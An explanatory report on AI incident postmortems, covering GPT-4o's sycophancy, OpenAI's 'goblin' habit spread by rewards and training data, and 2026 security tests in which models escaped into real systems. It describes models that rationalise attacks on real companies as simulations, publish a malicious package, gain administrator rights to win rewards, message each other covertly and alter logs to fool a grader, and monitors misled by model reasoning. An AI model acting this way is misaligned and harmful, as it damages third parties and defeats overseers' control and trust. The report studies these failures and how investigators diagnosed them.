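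If both signals are present at 30% each, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.70. Someone who tested either signal alone would have approved it.

The failure in OpenAI's review is easier to document than the cause in training. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as one would expect with a model that flatters. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's published principles discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it required before a release measured it. The company gave more weight to the test results and user feedback than to the expert testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to stop a release.

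By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". This report classes it as a specification fault, because the combined reward favoured answers the designers did not want. OpenAI could still fix it the way an engineer would fix a bad software release, because it had kept the old weights.

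### How the goblins spread

OpenAI took much longer to trace a stranger habit, its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins. A safety researcher noticed the habit after the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. A check showed that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says this did not seem alarming, but the mentions increased further with GPT-5.4, and the company investigated again.

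The first clue was that ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. Its instructions were to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate per answer about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

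OpenAI then used Codex, its programming agent, to compare the rewards for answers to the same training task that did and didn't contain "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers containing these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This is good evidence that the reward favoured such answers, but the words themselves may not be the reason, since an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a duller noun and scoring the answer again would test whether the word itself raised the score.

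The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it did not obviously explain the remaining third of the mentions. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without those instructions. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The habit had spread beyond the situation where it was rewarded, as bad behaviour had in the experiments on insecure code.

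OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Developers often use a model's answers as examples for further training. Once the model mentioned goblins more often, more of those examples contained them, and the next round of training made them more common still. OpenAI found many goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5's behavior gives this account some independent support, because the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

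OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so for that model OpenAI had to rely on an instruction in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The goblins return if a user removes the instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints its text.

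### What is left after the correction

A bug or a bad reward setting can therefore become a disposition, a tendency that the model carries in its weights after its cause has gone. Whether this happens depends mostly on whether the fault was present during training:

| Case | Where the fault was | Did training pass it on to the model? | What ends the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | Routing, a server setting and a token-selection step | No | Corrected software |
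| Grok, May 2025 | Instructions | No, by xAI's account | Restored instructions |
| Sakana, 2025 | Grader | No | A new search with a better grader |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Sign of the reward | Yes | New training with the right sign |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Balance of rewards | Yes | Return to the earlier weights |
| Goblins, 2025–26 | Reward for one personality | Yes | New training on filtered data |

Engineers normally fix a software fault by reproducing the failure, finding the change that caused it, repairing that change, and adding a regression test, which runs after every later change to check that the fault has not returned. Each of these steps is harder when the fault is in a model's weights.

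Whether a tester can reproduce a habit depends on how often it appears and how many answers they check. A habit that appears in one answer in a thousand has a 74% chance of not appearing in a test of 300 answers, and the tester needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Ordinary bugs can also be this hard to reproduce, as the token-selection fault in Claude was, but engineers eventually identified exactly what that code did wrong.

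Programmers often use bisection to find the change that caused a failure. If a program worked last month and fails today, they test the version halfway between, then keep halving the remaining interval. Ten tests are enough to find one bad change among a thousand. With a trained model, each test may need its own training run. Bisection also assumes that a single change caused the failure. In the invented example of the two reward signals, each signal passes on its own, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. OpenAI is accordingly cautious in its explanation of the GPT-4o update, which it describes as an early assessment.

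A developer can train a habit out of a model without knowing where it is stored, as Wang and colleagues did with the model trained on insecure code, whereas a programmer has to find a faulty line before correcting it. But retraining may also change other behaviour. Developers measure its success by how much less often the habit appears in their tests, and that improvement may not hold in other situations.

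Of the practices used to debug ordinary software, regression tests carry over best to AI systems. After its 2025 incident, Anthropic added checks for unexpected characters in Claude's output, and OpenAI began to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. But these tests cover only failures that someone has already noticed.

### The argument for ordinary engineering

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should think about AI as they do about electricity or the internet, rather than as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They say making the model itself safe should not be the main aim, because accidents and misuse depend on the system around it. They think safety should work more like computer security, where engineers keep finding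 and fixing particular weaknesses and never expect to finish. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

The postmortems give this view considerable support. Investigators could explain every case above without attributing a hidden goal to a model. They found the causes by comparing versions, counting words and removing lines, and the remedies were corrections, rollbacks and better tests. In most cases, somebody could have limited the damage without a new theory of AI, by watching a training run, enforcing a review process or listening to a tester who felt that something was wrong. A company that says its model "cheated" may also draw attention away from its own badly written grader. Leveson's accident investigations likewise support this view, since she looked for missing safeguards as well as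 failed parts.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) extend the argument to that year's break-ins by AI agents. These included one at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI partly blamed on faulty training environments. Kapoor and Narayanan offer their view as a middle ground between computer security specialists and AI safety researchers. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, also rejects the idea of rebellious machines but accepts that AI systems pose risks.

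*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but points out that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. It adds that some of their policies may be right for the opposite reason, that AI is abnormal enough to need strong defences urgently.

Another reply is that the failures have not gone away one by one, as fixed bugs would. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that reward hacking continued in 2026, with exploits that involved more steps, many of which looked deliberate. It cites a finding that in 72% of reward-hacking episodes the model wrote a rationale in its reasoning. MIRI has long argued that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, and a written rationale does not prove that a model has a stable goal. But if models respond to a repaired grader by finding a subtler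 loophole, developers may not be able to keep up by closing loopholes one at a time.

The goblins are useful evidence because they were harmless and neither side needs to exaggerate them. A patient investigation found a mundane cause, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But unlike an ordinary defect, the habit spread to settings where nothing had rewarded it, and then into the data for a later model. The word was also easy to search for, while a tendency to overstate test results would be harder to find. Ordinary engineering can handle such habits if developers trace them before the next model learns them, but OpenAI traced this one too late for GPT-5.5.

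## 2026: developers assign causes to incidents in security tests

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain why their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Developers run such tests to measure how well a model can attack computer systems before deciding what safeguards it needs. The usual format is capture the flag, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Developers switch off the safeguards that normally block such work, so the test is safe only if the model can't reach anything outside the practice network.

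On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own tests and found three incidents, which it described on July 30. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model lost contact with its practice target and broke into an unrelated company's application.

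### The July diagnosis

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its task and tools. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. Practice networks often contain realistic details, so a realistic target would not by itself show a model that it had left the exercise. The models kept to the task, and Anthropic saw no sign that they had goals of their own. The newest model stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was real, which Anthropic took as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better.

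On this account, a false belief caused the attacks, and the remedy was a sealed network and clearer instructions. But some evidence in the same post did not fit this account. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model carried on after recognising that the company was real. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation and published it.

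Anthropic had begun its review only a week earlier and, like the Therac-25's manufacturer after the first overdoses, had named a cause before testing it. Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in 9 of 43 runs of one of its tests, Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. An accidental connection could not explain this case because, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately switched internet access on.

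By August 31 Anthropic had blamed the incidents on a failure of operational security and two alignment problems (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On September 9 it published a much longer assessment, in which it classed the models' behaviour as misaligned. It named the problems biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, which means being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in July and had not yet studied as closely.

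### Testing what the models wrote

The July diagnosis relied on the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before they act. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was simulated. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements, and described several ways it had since checked those claims.

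Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

Part of that gap is reasonable, because Mythos 5 had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and the separate copies did not see those instructions. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the instructions make a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each new sign is three times as likely to appear on the real internet. After one sign, the odds still favour a simulation by 33 to 1. After five independent signs, they favour the real internet by 243 to 99, a probability of 71%. Real signs overlap, so more than five would be needed, but the run lasted over 1,800 actions. The model's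 answers also became less accurate during the run. When researchers paused the record and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged this up to 88% of the time just after it committed to the upload, but close to 0% of the time by the point when it published the package.

In the most informative experiment, researchers stopped the record at a chosen point, changed what the model had just seen, and let it continue many times. If the model had attacked because it falsely believed its target wasn't real, evidence against that belief should have made attacks less frequent. When researchers added signs of a real network just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, the share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the practice network in about 45% of reruns, the same as without those signs.

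| Model | What it wrote about its target | Effect of signs that the target was real | What stopped it in every rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | It expressed more doubt but acted as before | A flat statement that the machine was on the public internet |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Almost none | An operator's note prohibiting access |
| Research model | Part of a simulation, until near the end | It stopped in 5.5% of reruns | A sentence inserted into its reasoning that said the target was real |

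So the July explanation was partly right. Mythos 5 gave up its original route when the evidence was conclusive, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Opus 4.7 did have a false belief, but it was about permission. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut its rate of engaging with the system from 69% to 23%. It was reckless in failing to check whether it was authorised, a question it raised in only 1.5% of reruns.

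The research model's result undermined the most reassuring point in Anthropic's July post, that its newest model stopped when it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed that moment and allowed up to ten further actions, the model usually carried on. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic did not know which was closer to the truth.

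Anthropic also used a tool that translates the models' internal activity into ordinary sentences. At 44 of 234 points where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's descriptions indicated a real environment. The tool can invent things, and Anthropic treated this as weak evidence. It would not have justified a new diagnosis without the edited records.

Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Mythos 5 was clearly unusual, but the results do not show steady progress, because Opus 4.7, an older model, did so in 22% of runs. The rates are also hard to apply elsewhere, because an automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they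 wrote that the exercise was a simulation.

Anthropic ran one of its existing automated monitors on the Mythos 5 record, and the monitor made the same mistake as the July investigators. It flagged about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

### What training explains

Anthropic found no single root cause in training. It found mildly biased reasoning, such as the claim that a shortcut was technically within the rules, in roughly 2% to 4% of the training episodes it examined. The rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests that the rewards were not consistently encouraging such reasoning. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 also excused reckless acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these cases came from faulty computer tasks where the intended solution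 was unavailable. The model was right that those tasks were simulated, and it may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure.

Anthropic has better evidence about the effect of some training tasks it left out. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and was rewarded only for giving up on them. Anthropic released the other version because staff found it more usable and weak evidence suggested that the impossible tasks made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and gave it more of these tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is worst, was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The experiment shows that Anthropic could have reduced the biased reasoning, but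 it doesn't identify the cause.

Anthropic still calls the open network connection the proximate cause of the incidents and believes they would not have happened if the network had been sealed. In addition, none of the instructions stated which systems were in scope. When researchers told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task every time, soon after its target disappeared. An implementation error, a missing instruction and a trained disposition all contributed, and correcting either of the first two might have prevented at least some of the harm.

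### OpenAI's impossible tasks

On August 26, OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, with separate chapters on the lessons for security and for alignment. The alignment chapter covers why the models were looking for a way out of the test, and calls the behaviour reward hacking. OpenAI's accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

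The test had 898 tasks, each of which asked a model to exploit a particular software flaw. Its creators had warned that some might be impossible, and 198 of them, or 22%, had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many exchanged messages through an improvised channel, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved. Agents were also more likely to join in the longer they worked. Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, but the pattern is strong evidence that being stuck led agents to look for other approaches.

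OpenAI then searched its training records for the origin of this behaviour. In one training task, a model had to recreate a software library by comparing its outputs with those of a hidden original. The model found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. In another task, a model had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no control for setting it. The model gained administrator rights on its machine, used them to change the time and was also rewarded. As with the reversed sign in GPT-2's training, faults in the training setup rewarded behaviour that the model could then learn.

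Such out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model in the incident. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common overall, but the more serious ones increased sharply. This gives OpenAI a more specific explanation than Anthropic has, although the evidence is a trend, not an experiment. A model might also probe more because it gets better at finding openings. Retraining it without the faulty tasks would distinguish between the two explanations.

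In a related experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on faulty tasks, using 80 real training environments that models had cheated in or could have cheated in. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models ever did. The result supports OpenAI's explanation and agrees with earlier experiments on how reward hacking spreads, but it doesn't show how much faulty tasks contributed to the behavior of OpenAI's own model.

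OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In preliminary tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its previous level when they ran with the standard instructions and software from OpenAI's Codex product. The tendency therefore depended heavily on context, so the result is more reassuring about products than about future tests with unusual conditions.

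### Who investigates

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that public incident reports leave out an agent's chain of thought and browsing history. The developer is therefore usually the first to name a cause. For the Hugging Face case, OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven agreed questions about what the agents had done, how they had worked together, and what reasons they had written for joining an attack they recognised as out of scope.

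The terms of METR's investigation, set out in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. METR therefore could not check whether training had rewarded the probing, or examine why OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew its account of those warnings from OpenAI's report. The outside analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but only OpenAI's dealt with the cause in training.

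OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this concern had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. One commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the NTSB, which investigated Uber's test car, and suggested that the law might have to require this.

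METR has since published questions it thinks an investigation should answer, including what motivated the behaviour, what in training caused it and whether the developer's fixes address that cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain the model without part of its training data (an ablation), which would test OpenAI's explanation directly.

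Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. The agreement gives METR wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR has also worked for the company on other terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the company's internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. On October 15 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees', and that it could require narrow redactions but not veto their reports.

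Better access does not necessarily let readers check the conclusions. METR could state its main findings freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns a different subject. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. An account of what went wrong in training would probably contain the same kind of information.

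### What depends on the label

Diagnosing an incident as an operational failure is convenient for a developer. In the newsletter essay *The purchasable half*, scenarica observes that a company can repair the container, add a monitor and run the same model again the next day. The diagnosis also shifts some of the blame to contractors, who have their own interests. Irregular told Axios that it was still conducting its own investigation (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

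A diagnosis of misalignment is more damaging to a developer. On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the recent incidents. But the diagnosis can also be useful to a developer. Anthropic cited the incidents in support of industry-wide limits on the pace of AI development. Calling alignment an unsolved problem for the whole field can also draw attention away from one company's decisions, although Anthropic disclosed its decision to drop the impossible tasks from Mythos 5's training.

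Outside critics disagreed about how far to treat the incidents as engineering failures. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, considers the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem and would prefer the dry style of a crash report to stories about excited agents. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* accuses the company of treating the problem as mostly prosaic. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* criticises people who see only engineering failures and dismiss any other description as anthropomorphism. The dispute had also reached Congress, where a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on September 30. METR's president, Painter (2026), stressed in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done.

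This argument is partly about words, but the labels also help predict which repairs will work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a harmful action alone does not prove misalignment, because a model may have had a harmless reason for it. A simple filter may be enough for a model that crossed a boundary by mistake, but a model that meant to cross it will find a way round the filter. Anthropic's edited records are useful for testing such predictions. Haldar's view is right about prevention, since a sealed network would have stopped the Claude incidents. But it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 kept going as the signs of a real network grew stronger, or what the model would do if another seal failed.

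### Incidents and defects in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, normally within 15 days. The term covers deaths or injuries that result from tampering with a model's weights or losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

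Nobody is known to have been hurt in these intrusions, so only the rule on deception seems likely to apply. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. OpenAI's models tried to alter their outputs and logs to fool the automated grader, but the company found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. Lawyers could argue over whether a grader counts as monitoring, and whether a hacking test is designed to elicit deception. In such a case, whether the developer must report the incident depends partly on its own diagnosis of its model.

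The European Union's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning. Only individuals can claim compensation under the rules, so Hugging Face could not have used them, and they would not cover a research model that its developer never put on the market. A person harmed by a commercial model would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not whether the defect began in the code, the instructions or the training. If the developer refuses to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
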